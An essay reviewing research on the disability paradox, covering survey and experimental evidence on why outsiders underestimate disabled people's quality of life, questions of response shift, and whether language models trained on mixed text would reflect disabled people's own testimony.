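# The disability paradox and whether language models learn from disabled people's testimony

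## The gap between disabled people's reports and other people's predictions

The disability paradox is the finding that people with serious disabilities often report a good quality of life, while people without those disabilities expect such a life to go badly. The name comes from a 1999 article, and the finding is now widely cited in medicine, health economics and the philosophy of disability.

It also raises the question of whose view of disability appears in the answers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, including what disabled people have written about their own lives and a great deal that doctors, journalists, novelists and strangers online have written about them. Where the two disagree, a model's answers could reflect either view. Survey researchers have quantified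 both views, so one can ask a model for an estimate and see which figure it is closer to.

### What the gap compares

An insider report is what a person with a condition says about their quality of life, meaning how well their life is going. An outsider prediction is what a person without the condition says life with it is like, or would be like for them. The gap is the average insider report minus the average outsider prediction, for the same condition and on the same scale. If people with paraplegia rated their lives at 7 out of 10 on average and people without it guessed 4, the gap would be 3 points. People are insiders only to conditions they have, so a deaf person without paraplegia is an outsider to paraplegia.

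Researchers measure quality of life in several ways, and the size of the gap may depend on which they choose.

- Mood is how a person feels at a given time. A typical question is "How happy do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?"
- Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole: "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?"
- Health-state utility is a number for the value of a state of health, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Researchers get it by asking about trade-offs: "How many years in full health would be as good, to you, as ten years with paraplegia?" An answer of eight years gives a utility of 0.8.

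Mood, life satisfaction and utility can differ in the same person without any confusion on her part. She may be in good spirits most days, rate her life at 8 out of 10, and still be willing to give up a year or two of it to walk again. Health economists compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are utilities multiplied by years of life, so a low utility for a condition has direct consequences for the people who have it. In several of the best-known studies of the paradox, participants rated their overall quality of life in words such as "good" or "excellent", which is closest to life satisfaction but doesn't exactly match any of the three measures.

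These are all psychological or survey measures, but philosophers usually use "well-being" to mean how well a life is in fact going for the person living it. A high rating does not by definition mean that a life is going well in this sense.

This gap is separate from any difference between how disabled and nondisabled people rate their own lives. Some writers have claimed that the two groups' ratings do not differ at all. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill 1999), a list of findings that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled with Gill's advice, cites a 1973 study by Cameron and colleagues in which 190 physically disabled people and 195 nondisabled people did not differ on life satisfaction, frustration or mood. The list also includes a study in which elderly paralyzed veterans rated their quality of life above that of similar men without disabilities. But campaigners picked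 these studies to make a case, and the wider literature is less favorable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), which relies on a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, most studies find that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than nondisabled people do, and much lower for certain disabilities. Hiller also argues that prejudice and bad social arrangements do not account for all of the difference.

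Disabled people may on average be a little less satisfied than others and still be far more satisfied than others suppose. The paradox depends only on the second claim, and the encyclopedia's entry supports the campaigners on it. The entry states that most people with disabilities report a high quality of life, much higher than nondisabled people estimate.

### The article that named the paradox

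For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, working from a list of topics but letting the conversation vary. Among respondents with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger contrast this with the view of "most external observers", to whom such people "seem to live an undesirable daily existence".

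A little under half of the respondents with moderate to serious disabilities did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent, a more modest result than the article's fame might suggest. The study also included interviews only with disabled people. It assumed outsiders' views rather than measuring them, so it cannot give the size of the gap.

Albrecht and Devlieger mainly wanted to explain the paradox, and they based their explanation on what interviewees said about balance. People who reported a good life and people who reported a poor one both described quality of life as depending on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with other people and their surroundings. In *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) define body as physical function, mind as rational and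 intellectual capacity, and spirit as a sense of belonging to some higher order or of having a purpose beyond oneself. On this account, an impairment affects one part of the balance. It may upset the whole, or the person may restore the balance by other means.

Mavaddat and colleagues used the same scheme on interviews with 28 stroke survivors in the UK, four to six months after the stroke. They measured self-rated health, which is narrower than quality of life, and looked at mismatches in both directions. Eight people called their health good or excellent despite significant physical disability, and seven called theirs fair or poor with almost none. The first group talked about small daily goals, optimism, gratitude and encouragement from family and therapists; one woman described with some pride how she had got in and out of the bath without help. The second group more often spoke of pain,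 tiredness, low mood and worry about recovery. The sample was small and left out people with severe language or cognitive impairments. It also included nobody with both significant disability and poor self-rated health, though such people certainly exist. Interviews of this kind also can't show whether optimism raised the ratings or whether people who were recovering well had more reason to be optimistic.

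Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, a commentary on Albrecht and Devlieger's article, rejected the idea that a good life with a disability is paradoxical. He explains his reasoning most clearly in a later essay, *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (Koch, 2005). Disabled people's high ratings of their lives are surprising only to someone who expects a description of a person's physical condition to predict how good their life is, which Koch thinks is wrong. He argues that quality of life depends on age, education, work, income, family, expectations and social support, and for disabled people also on such things as curb cuts and transport. A questionnaire that gives healthy people a clinical description and asks them to rate the resulting life leaves out nearly all of this. The respondents have no first-hand knowledge of it either, so in Koch's view they judge out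 of ignorance.

Koch also objects that researchers treat disabled people's satisfaction as the thing to explain. One of the two papers he reviews, for example, lists eight ways in which disabled people adapt to their condition. He would rather ask why outsiders misjudge their satisfaction. Twenty years after the article that named the paradox, a group of US physicians and survey researchers similarly called the concept somewhat outdated because it assumes that people without disabilities have the authority to define a good life.

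Koch's reply seems right about the word "paradox", but it takes the gap for granted and assigns blame for it, which requires separate evidence. In the 2005 essay, Koch bases that blame on the published accounts of disabled people and their families, his work with hundreds of families, and his own experience. Those are reasons to take insider reports seriously, but they do not test whether the reports are accurate. Koch directs his hostility to questionnaires at those that ask healthy people to predict, but if life quality is too complex for a short scale to capture, then the percentages of disabled people who tick "good" or "excellent" are weaker evidence too.

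### Two surveys of health professionals

For *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 233 emergency nurses, technicians, residents and attending physicians at three major US trauma centers, and 153 completed it. The staff had to imagine that they had sustained a severe spinal cord injury. The researchers then compared their answers with ratings that 128 survivors of high-level injuries had given in earlier research.

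Only 17 percent of the staff expected that their quality of life would be average or better, while 86 percent of the survivors rated theirs that way. Similarly, 18 percent of the staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of the survivors were. These differences of 69 and 74 percentage points compare shares of people above a threshold, not average scores, so they cannot be read as points on a 10-point scale. They are still too large for any plausible objection to the wording to explain away.

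The staff's expectations went together with their views about treatment. Forty-one percent thought resuscitation after severe spinal cord injury was too aggressive, and 28 percent thought future quality of life should help determine which interventions a patient gets. If they had such an injury themselves, 22 percent would want nothing done to keep them alive, and another 23 percent would want only pain relief. Gerhart and Corbet, describing the same survey elsewhere, add that only 22 percent would want every intervention needed to survive.

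The comparison has weaknesses. The answers came from separate surveys of different people. The survey of survivors could include only those who had lived long enough to take part, and people who were doing very badly may have been less likely to respond. The staff were imagining their own lives after an injury, perhaps including the shock of the first weeks, while the survivors were describing lives they already had. These weaknesses might explain some of the gap between 86 and 17, but probably not all of it.

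The more recent survey is quoted more often and has a much better sample of professionals, but it is a weaker test. *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a random sample of 1,400 US physicians from seven specialties. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 714 of them completed it, a weighted response rate of 61 percent. The researchers asked whether people with significant disability have an overall quality of life that is a lot better, a little better, the same, a little worse or a lot worse than that of people without disability. In total, 82.4 percent of physicians chose one of the last two answers, which the researchers combined.

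Iezzoni, who has multiple sclerosis, had expected most physicians to answer "worse", but not so many. In *Physician Biases Toward People with Disability and Implications for Care Delivery*, an interview with Martin and Opthof, she pointed out that physicians could have given "the same" as a safe answer but evidently saw no need to. About 36 percent of the physicians surveyed said that they or a family member had a significant disability, so some were presumably disabled themselves. This group was no less likely than the other physicians to answer "worse" (84.0 against 81.7 percent).

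This survey shows that a negative view of life with significant disability is very common among US doctors, and that they state it openly. It has no disabled comparison group, so it cannot show a gap, and by itself it does not show that the physicians were mistaken. If disabled people do rate their lives somewhat lower on average, as Hiller's review finds, then "a little worse" is a defensible answer about averages, and the 82.4 percent figure combines that answer with "a lot worse". The question also covers every kind of significant disability, from blindness to serious mental illness, and Iezzoni and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might have answered differently about particular conditions. They were worried about the consequences of these views. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some US plans for rationing scarce treatment explicitly excluded disabled people, and in March 2020 a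 federal civil rights office had to warn against denying care on the basis of assumed quality of life.

Only Gerhart and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to the same question, and they did so only for spinal cord injury. Gill's list also includes a 1990 study by Cushman and Dijkers, which made a more direct comparison in one respect because staff judged the same patients who reported. People in rehabilitation after spinal cord injury rated their own depression at about the level of the general population, and hospital staff consistently overestimated it. This suggests a gap in mood as well as in overall ratings, though again only for spinal cord injury.

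### From the survey gap to language models

Whether a language model would reproduce the outsiders' view depends partly on how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Over many billions of repetitions, the model gains a great deal of information about what people write. Pretraining has no separate signal for truth, so a wheelchair user's account of an ordinary happy week and a columnist's remark that he would rather die than be paralyzed are both text to predict. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes how it responds to users. Raters and developers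 may prefer answers that are accurate, kind or cautious, and most of them will be outsiders to any given disability.

There is nevertheless a natural argument that a model should end up closer to disabled people's own reports. It has five steps.

1. The gap exists. For the same condition, on the same scale, insider reports are on average higher than outsider predictions. The evidence from spinal cord injury is strong, but the claim has to hold for other conditions, and separately for mood, life satisfaction and health-state utility.

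2. The gap is mostly the outsiders' error. Koch believes this, and psychologists have proposed a mechanism for it, the focusing illusion, in which people overrate the effect of whatever feature of a life they have been asked to think about. The main rival explanation is response shift: disabled people may have changed their standards or their use of the scale, so that their "good" no longer means what an outsider's "good" means.

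3. Insiders' testimony carries the correction. Outsiders could be wrong without disabled people's writing being what would put them right. Some disabled people write that disability has improved their lives and others that it has made them worse, and advocates have good reason to write about poverty, exclusion and institutions. A reader might take in a lot of such testimony and come away with a gloomier estimate than the surveys support.

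4. A listener can be corrected by it. People who hear or read the testimony would have to revise their predictions, and not merely feel more sympathy. The physicians with disability in their own families give some reason for doubt here, although the survey did not record what they had heard from their relatives.

5. A model trained on mixed text would be corrected too. This is the step that is specific to AI. It requires that training on both kinds of writing moves the model's answers toward the insiders' figures, when the outsiders' assumptions are in the same collection and may well be more common there.

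Asking models for their own estimates directly tests only the last step, and how to interpret the results depends on the earlier steps. If outsiders are mostly wrong, a model that matches their predictions has repeated their mistake, even though its training data included testimony that corrects it. If instead disabled people's ratings are high mainly because they use the scale differently, the same output might be a fair estimate of what an outsider means by quality of life. A model that matched disabled people's ratings would then be copying their answers without having learned anything about how their lives go.

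## Why nondisabled people predict a low quality of life

Nondisabled people can underestimate disabled people's quality of life for several reasons. Someone asked about paraplegia may think only about the paralysis, forget that people get used to things, or picture the week after the accident. They may know too little about the condition to picture anything but the worst, or they may hold disabled people's lives in low regard. All of these errors lower the estimate, so researchers can't tell from a low prediction in a survey which of them produced it. Experiments can separate the errors somewhat better, because each should shrink under different conditions.

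### Attention to the disability

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) named the focusing illusion. A woman who has used a wheelchair for years spends much of her day thinking about food or gossip, like anyone else, but a stranger imagining her life thinks about the wheelchair and so gives it too much weight.

Their main experiment tested beliefs about living in California, not about disability. They asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own life satisfaction or that of a similar student at another university, from −5 to 5. After adjustment for demographic differences, self-ratings in the two regions were practically identical. But students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, by about 0.6 points, and they gave climate more importance when rating someone in the other region. This is good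 evidence for the illusion, but an error of 0.6 points on an 11-point scale is modest.

If the same illusion lowers predictions about disability, getting people to think about the rest of life should raise them. *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2001) reports three experiments that tested this with members of the public. Participants rated quality of life with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and considered how the condition would affect many areas of life. The researchers used ten versions of the questionnaire, varying details such as the list of areas and whether people first rated their own current lives. Ratings were significantly higher after the exercise than before it in only one instance. That increase was small, and one positive result among so many attempts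 is not far from what chance would produce.

Baron, Asch and colleagues (2003) found a similar result in a web study, *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*. They had people rate separate attributes of life with a disorder and combined the ratings in a weighted average. This should have kept people from overlooking the less affected attributes, but the difference between ratings by people with and without the disorder did not shrink and may have grown.

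These results count against the focusing illusion as a main cause, though they don't rule it out. Asking people how paraplegia would affect their friendships, work and hobbies keeps their attention on paraplegia, so the exercise may not have widened their focus as intended. Ubel and colleagues acknowledged that the idea could be tested in other ways. But the direct tests give the illusion much less support than one might expect, given how often it is presented as the standard explanation of the disability paradox.

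### Failure to foresee adaptation

Adaptation is the return of mood or satisfaction toward its earlier level after a lasting change in health. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, treat the failure to foresee adaptation as a cause of wrong predictions separate from narrow attention. They argue that people don't anticipate how quickly they will make sense of a bad event and recover from it emotionally. If this is the main error, predictions should be roughly right for the first weeks of a disability and much too low for later years.

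The two causes are hard to separate completely. Schkade and Kahneman think people adapt partly because their attention moves elsewhere once the condition is no longer new, so an outsider who fails to foresee this makes both mistakes.

The best experiment on this question compares people's predictions of mood with moods recorded as they happen. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied people with kidney failure who were on dialysis, which meant having a machine filter their blood three times a week for about three hours each time. They recruited patients at nine centers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and matched 49 of them with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and all of them for at least three months.

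Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. For most participants, it beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day, and they recorded what their mood had been just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy participants 43 times. Before and after the week, participants estimated how much of their time they would spend at each of the five mood levels in a typical week. At the end, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their moods would be if they were that patient. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney disease. The researchers turned each set of estimates into an average on the same scale.

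| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The week itself, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Patients' measured mood was 0.13 points below that of healthy participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 points, so the patients may really have been slightly less happy. Healthy people predicted an average mood on the unpleasant side of neutral, far below the patients' actual average, which was clearly on the pleasant side.

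Even after several years of dialysis, the patients evidently also overestimated how much kidney disease had lowered their mood, though by less than healthy people did. They thought that without the disease their mood would average 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. Going by their estimates for a typical week, they believed the disease had lowered their mood by 0.55 points. Healthy people's estimates imply a drop of 1.05 points, while the measured difference was 0.13.

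Repeated sampling avoids several problems with a single survey answer. A person summing up months of life relies on memory, which gives too much weight to peaks and endings and too little to how long each mood lasted. She may also be used to sounding cheerful for family and nurses, which is harder to keep up through dozens of quick answers at unplanned moments. The mood question did not mention dialysis, so it did not prompt her to judge her life as a patient's. Averaging many answers also reduces the effect of one bad afternoon.

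Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients and healthy people meant different things by "very pleasant", so response shift remains a possibility. Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined gave a similar average, 0.74, on a short questionnaire about their usual mood. The patients who took part reported slightly more pain than healthy people, but the difference was not significant, so the result may not apply to painful conditions.

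The study also does not quite show what its title claims, that healthy people are ignorant of adaptation. Riis and colleagues inferred that the patients had adapted because their mood was normal, but never measured their mood before they became ill. The patients' mood was unrelated to how long they had been on dialysis. They may have adapted within the first three months of dialysis or during the illness that led to it, or their mood may never have fallen far. Healthy people's predictions were wrong in all of these cases, but narrow attention could have caused the error as easily as ignorance of adaptation. Telling these explanations apart requires studies that follow people from before they become disabled.

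### Imagining the first weeks

Nondisabled people may also be answering a different question than the researcher intended. When asked about life with paraplegia, they imagine becoming paraplegic, including the accident, the hospital and the news from the surgeon. Emergency staff like those in Gerhart and colleagues' survey may be especially likely to do this, because they see patients in the first hours after a spinal injury.

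If nondisabled people predicted low moods mainly because they pictured the start of a condition, telling them how long they had lived with it should help a great deal. Riis and colleagues told 42 of their 49 healthy participants to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year. Those 42 still predicted an average mood of −0.35, hardly better than the −0.38 for the whole group. The seven participants without this instruction are too few for a proper comparison, and people told to imagine a second year may still picture the first day. But the result suggests that specifying the time does not remove the confusion.

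The first weeks after a disabling injury may not be as bad as outsiders think. Schkade and Kahneman cite a 1982 study by Silver in which people with paraplegia had mostly positive feelings a few weeks after their accidents. Riis and colleagues suggest that their patients made the reverse error, imagining the delight of a cure when they tried to imagine always having been healthy.

### Thin descriptions

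Survey questions often describe a condition in a sentence or two, and someone with no experience of it has to imagine the rest. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) studied how people do this for lung disease. They surveyed 159 patients and 196 prospective jurors in Philadelphia who said they had no experience of the disease. Participants rated quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health), a scale that is closer to a rating of health than of mood.

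Some participants saw only one case, either mild or severe. The person in the mild case became short of breath only after heavy exertion, such as jogging three blocks, and may have been fitter than most Americans. The healthy group rated this life 54.9 on average, and the patients rated it 70.3. The person in the severe case was short of breath while sitting in a chair, and the two groups gave similar ratings, 39.1 and 41.6. The healthy group seems to have reacted to the words "lung condition" and paid too little attention to how severe it was.

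When other participants saw five cases in order of severity, the difference between ratings of the mildest and most severe cases was 45 points instead of 16 for healthy people and 67 instead of 29 for patients. The extra cases raised ratings of the mild condition and lowered ratings of the severe one, which suggests that descriptions with little detail make conditions seem alike more than they make every condition seem terrible. Lacey and colleagues explain the healthy group's pattern with prospect theory, a theory of choice in which the first step down from one's present state matters most and each further step matters less. On this account, the step from health to mild lung disease matters more to healthy people than any further step in severity.

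The written description's lack of detail could still have contributed to the error about dialysis. The patients in Riis and colleagues' study gave the description almost the same mood rating as their own typical week, so it was probably a fair summary. But the patients, unlike the healthy participants, could fill in missing details from memory.

### Stigma

Disability advocates often say, less forgivingly, that people predict bad lives because they look down on disabled people or find dependence shameful. If stigma causes the low predictions, they should be lower for more stigmatized conditions even where the practical limits are the same, and they should stay low after people learn the details. A good experiment would compare such conditions or measure people's attitudes alongside their predictions. Riis and colleagues and Lacey and colleagues did neither, so the evidence for this explanation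 is indirect.

Nondisabled people's low predictions come partly from attitudes to extreme conditions. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, cites a survey in which 62 percent of healthcare professionals would not want doctors to keep them alive in a minimally conscious state, in which a person shows only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. Graham suggests that respondents may expect unbearable suffering, or may think it undignified to depend completely on others. The second view is a judgment about worth, and someone who holds it might not change their mind on learning that such patients are often in a good mood.

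There is also some evidence that stigma is not the only cause. Healthy people badly misjudged quality of life with kidney failure and mild lung disease, which are probably not among the most stigmatized conditions. In the web study by Baron and colleagues, the difference between people with and without a disorder varied by disorder in both direction and size, which would be odd if general contempt for ill and disabled people were the main cause. Stigma probably lowers predictions further for some conditions, perhaps especially those that involve dependence or intellectual disability, but these studies don't show by how much.

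### How much each cause explains

Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues (2005) argue in their review *Misimagining the unimaginable* that people often mispredict how unfamiliar circumstances will make them feel, and overestimate the emotional effect of chronic illness and disability. The experiments support this general conclusion better than they support any exact estimate of how much each cause contributes to the error.

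In the dialysis study, healthy people's prediction was 1.08 points lower than the patients' measured mood. A small part of this gap may have nothing to do with illness, because healthy people also underestimated their own mood, by 0.16 points when predicting it and 0.23 when recalling it. If they underestimated their mood on dialysis by the same amount, this would account for about 15 to 21 percent of the gap. Most of the rest reflects a belief that dialysis would make them much less happy, and the study can't show how much of that belief comes from narrow attention, ignorance of adaptation or the other causes.

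*What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?* (2009) points out a further problem with some comparisons between groups. Disabled people usually rate their own lives while outsiders often rate someone else's, so researchers may mistake a difference between judging oneself and judging others for an effect of disability. That difference can be considerable even when disability isn't involved. In the California study, students rated their own life satisfaction at 2.79 on average and that of a similar student elsewhere at 1.99. Riis and colleagues avoided this problem by asking healthy people to imagine themselves on dialysis.

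### People who live with a disabled relative

A parent or spouse who has lived with a disabled person for twenty years should be free of most of these errors, because they have seen ordinary days as well as hospital stays and don't depend on a questionnaire for details. If they still underestimate the person's quality of life, some of the causes above must persist despite close contact.

Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia expected bad moods 43 percent of the time and good ones 32 percent. Those who had known someone as a friend or relative expected bad moods 20 percent of the time and good ones 53 percent. Contact was associated with a brighter view, but the researchers had no measured moods to check it against, and students may have stayed closer to people with paraplegia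 who were happy.

In Iezzoni and colleagues' survey, physicians who had a disability or a disabled family member were no less likely than other physicians to think that disabled people have a worse quality of life. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true because the survey asked physicians to compare life with and without a disability. A man can know that his disabled brother is usually in good spirits and still believe that his brother would be happier without the disability.

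The dialysis patients show how such a belief can survive experience. They lived with the condition and reported their own moods accurately, but they misjudged how they would have felt if healthy. A relative has the same trouble, because nobody can observe how the disabled person would have felt without the disability. A relative can therefore watch someone adapt for years and still fail to appreciate adaptation. A question about the disability can also make someone who rarely thinks about it in daily life focus narrowly on it again, and a carer who spends most of their time with the disabled person on medication and lifting may already have that narrow focus.

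Relatives who predict a low quality of life aren't relying on a thin description of the disability. They are also less likely to be imagining its onset, except perhaps those whose strongest memory is of the accident. Stigma can still influence them, since people absorb ideas about dignity and dependence from outside the family. Some disabled people also can't correct their relatives' mistaken views. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham and Naci, 2021) discusses relatives who must make decisions for patients unable to communicate reliably. These relatives often have a broader idea of recovery than doctors do and ask whether the patient would find the resulting life acceptable, but they still have to judge from outside how that life feels.

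### Which causes would leave traces in text

A language model learns the results of these errors from people's writing, so the cause of an error matters here mainly if it affects what people write. The following points are inferences from how each error works, because the experiments tested people and did not examine published writing.

Stigma should leave the clearest traces in text, because people put it into words. *I Am a Wheelchair User. My Life Is Worth Living*, an opinion piece in Compact, disputes a description of extreme disability as "being imprisoned in a body that had died around me". The writer contrasts such "anticipated terrors" with "lived realities". Training a model on that article would expose it to the outsider's description together with the disabled writer's reply.

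Narrow attention would affect text less obviously, through what people choose to write about. People mostly mention a disability when it is relevant, so a wheelchair user would mention her wheelchair when describing a bad flight but probably not when reviewing a novel. This would affect disabled people's own writing as well as commentary by others. Imagining the onset of a disability would have a similar effect if journalists and novelists prefer to write about the accident rather than the uneventful years that follow. Failure to foresee adaptation would appear in remarks such as "I could never live like that". Accounts of adaptation would also be scarcer, because people who have stopped thinking about their condition have less reason to write about it.

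Healthy people's tendency to underrate their own moods is probably too slight to affect a language model much. Thin descriptions of a disease are partly a product of questionnaires, but users' questions to a model can also lack detail. A user who asks how satisfied people with lung disease are, without saying how severe it is, gives the model less information than Lacey and colleagues gave their jurors, who read how much exertion left the person short of breath. The model has to fill in the missing details from whatever is associated with the disease's name in its training data.

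## How far disabled people's reports can be taken at face value

Nondisabled people make mistakes about disability, but that alone doesn't show that disabled people's ratings are accurate. If nondisabled people guess that life with a condition is a 4 out of 10 and people who have the condition rate it 7, both could be wrong and the right answer could be 5.5. The argument holds only if the gap is mostly nondisabled people's error, so it matters how far disabled people's ratings might be too high.

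Disabled people's reports of a good quality of life could be misleading in two main ways. People may use the rating scale differently after they become disabled, or the people who answer surveys may be doing much better than those who can't or don't.

### Three kinds of response shift

The usual definition of response shift, which Sprangers and Schwartz published in 1999, covers three changes that can alter a person's answer to the same question.

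- Recalibration is a change in what the numbers mean to the person. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain 5.
- A change in priorities is a change in how much different parts of life matter. A woman who can no longer run may come to care less about sport and more about her religion.
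- A change in concept is a change in what the person thinks a good life is. Someone who used to think that independence meant doing everything unaided may come to think that it means deciding how things are done.

Only recalibration makes a report misleading about how satisfied the person is. The pain patient was in as much pain as before, and a doctor who saw the rating fall from 7 to 5 would wrongly conclude that the pain had eased. The woman who cares more about religion may really be more satisfied, because changing priorities is one way people adapt. A change in someone's concept of a good life can also leave her truly satisfied, although she and an outsider may then mean different things by the phrase. Whether her new standards are as good as her old ones is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as adaptive preference.

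Recalibration, a change in how people use the rating scale, clearly happens. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview studies, found evidence in ten of them that researchers interpreted as recalibration. Patients compared themselves with people in worse health, or with their own worst periods, and some lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But comparing themselves with people who are worse off might also make patients feel better, and interviews can't easily distinguish this from recalibration.

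Recalibration can also hide improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no improvement in their quality of life. Their standards may have risen as their health improved.

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* takes the more pessimistic view that differences in scale use make satisfaction ratings a poor basis for judging welfare. Some of its evidence comes from vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so researchers can see who gives generous ratings. When researchers used vignettes to correct the ratings from ten European countries, Denmark fell from first place to fifth. This shows that groups can use a scale differently, but not that disabled people use it differently from everyone else, or differently enough to account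 for the gap.

### Testing whether patients use the scale differently

The most direct test is *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), which surveyed 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither, all from an online panel. Participants rated quality of life in 23 circumstances, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes, saw all 25 items ordered by rating, and could make changes. Finally, they rated their own quality of life.

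If people with lung disease see it as others do but rate more generously, they should rate everything higher, and lung disease should keep its place in their ranking. If they think life with lung disease is better than others suppose, it should move up their ranking while the other items stay in the same order.

The results fit the second possibility. Both groups of patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than people with neither disease did. All three groups gave the same average rating across the full list and used about the same range of the scale. Patients with one disease didn't rate the other disease differently than people with neither did.

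| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Neither disease | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, as described | 54.4 | about 58 (estimate) | 54.8 |
| Diabetes, as described | 63.6 | 65.1 | about 74 (estimate) |
| Own quality of life | 82.7 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The two estimates, which follow from the significance tests that Lacey and colleagues report, show a limit of the study, especially for lung disease. People with lung disease rated the described disease only about 3 points higher than people with neither disease did, but they rated their own lives about 15 points higher than the description. Those who said their own condition was similar to the one described rated their lives at 72.3, so the larger difference wasn't due to the description being of a worse case. The ranking test doesn't cover this difference, because participants' own lives weren't among the items they ranked.

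Patients may have rated their own lives higher because they were thinking about their whole lives, not just the disease. They may also have graded themselves leniently. Lacey and colleagues cite a survey in which older people rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the scale said only "perfect health", they seemed to assume it meant for their age. So the ranking test is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it doesn't rule out leniency about themselves in particular.

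Healthy people also grade themselves leniently, though. *Visual analogue scales* reports how people with dementia and their carers answered on three versions of a rating scale. Patients rated themselves 74.0 on average on one version and 59.9 on another. Carers' average ratings of themselves fell about as much between the same two versions, from 75.7 to 59.5. The carers also rated the patients lower than the patients rated themselves on all three versions, by between 6 and 21 points depending on the version. Dementia is a difficult case, because some patients may not fully recognize their own condition, but the comparison suggests that healthy people's self-ratings depend on the standard as much as patients' do.

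### Former patients who answer like outsiders

People who have recovered from a condition might seem to be ideal judges of it, since they have lived both with and without it. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) studied people who had received a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. The study surveyed 195 patients by mail, including 100 whose operation had since been reversed, restoring normal bowel function. It also surveyed 567 members of the public online. The main measure was health-state utility.

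Former patients, who had lived with a colostomy themselves, valued life with one much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. Lack of experience therefore can't fully explain the gap between current patients and the public. This is a problem for Koch's view that healthy people judge disabled lives badly out of ignorance.

The study doesn't settle which group was right. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremembered, and reconstructed their time with the colostomy from a theory about how bad having one must be. This is plausible, since the dialysis patients in Riis and colleagues' study also seem to have overestimated how much worse illness had made their lives. But it's also possible that current patients make the best of a situation they can't change, and that former patients are freer to be candid.

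The two groups may also have had different experiences. Some former patients probably knew from the start that their colostomy might be temporary, and Lacey and colleagues cite evidence that the prospect of improvement can hinder adaptation. These patients might correctly remember a worse experience than patients with permanent colostomies were having. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after the reversal to tell these explanations apart.

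### What people count when they rate their lives

Current patients may also be answering a different question from the one outsiders have in mind. In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) studied people in the Netherlands with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyzes the body and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. They interviewed 11 people about having a feeding tube and used a colleague's interviews and observations of another 28.

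Pols and Limburg disagree with Albrecht and Devlieger's description of quality of life as a matter of balance. They think that when people with ALS are asked about their quality of life, they look for things they still enjoy or value and don't weigh these against what they have lost. One woman who could no longer get out of bed talked about the birthday party her children had given her and said that her mind was clear. She had come to take her paralysis for granted and no longer compared her life with one in which she could walk. People can't take symptoms such as nausea and fatigue for granted in this way, because these symptoms make it hard to enjoy anything.

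If Pols and Limburg are right, a high rating is an honest answer to the question "Is there much in your life that you value?" An outsider may hear it as an answer to "How does your life compare with what it would be without ALS?" The difference between these questions would help explain why someone can call her life good and still be willing to give up years of it for a cure. Disabled people aren't unusual in this, since healthy people probably don't rate their lives lower for lacking things they never expected to have.

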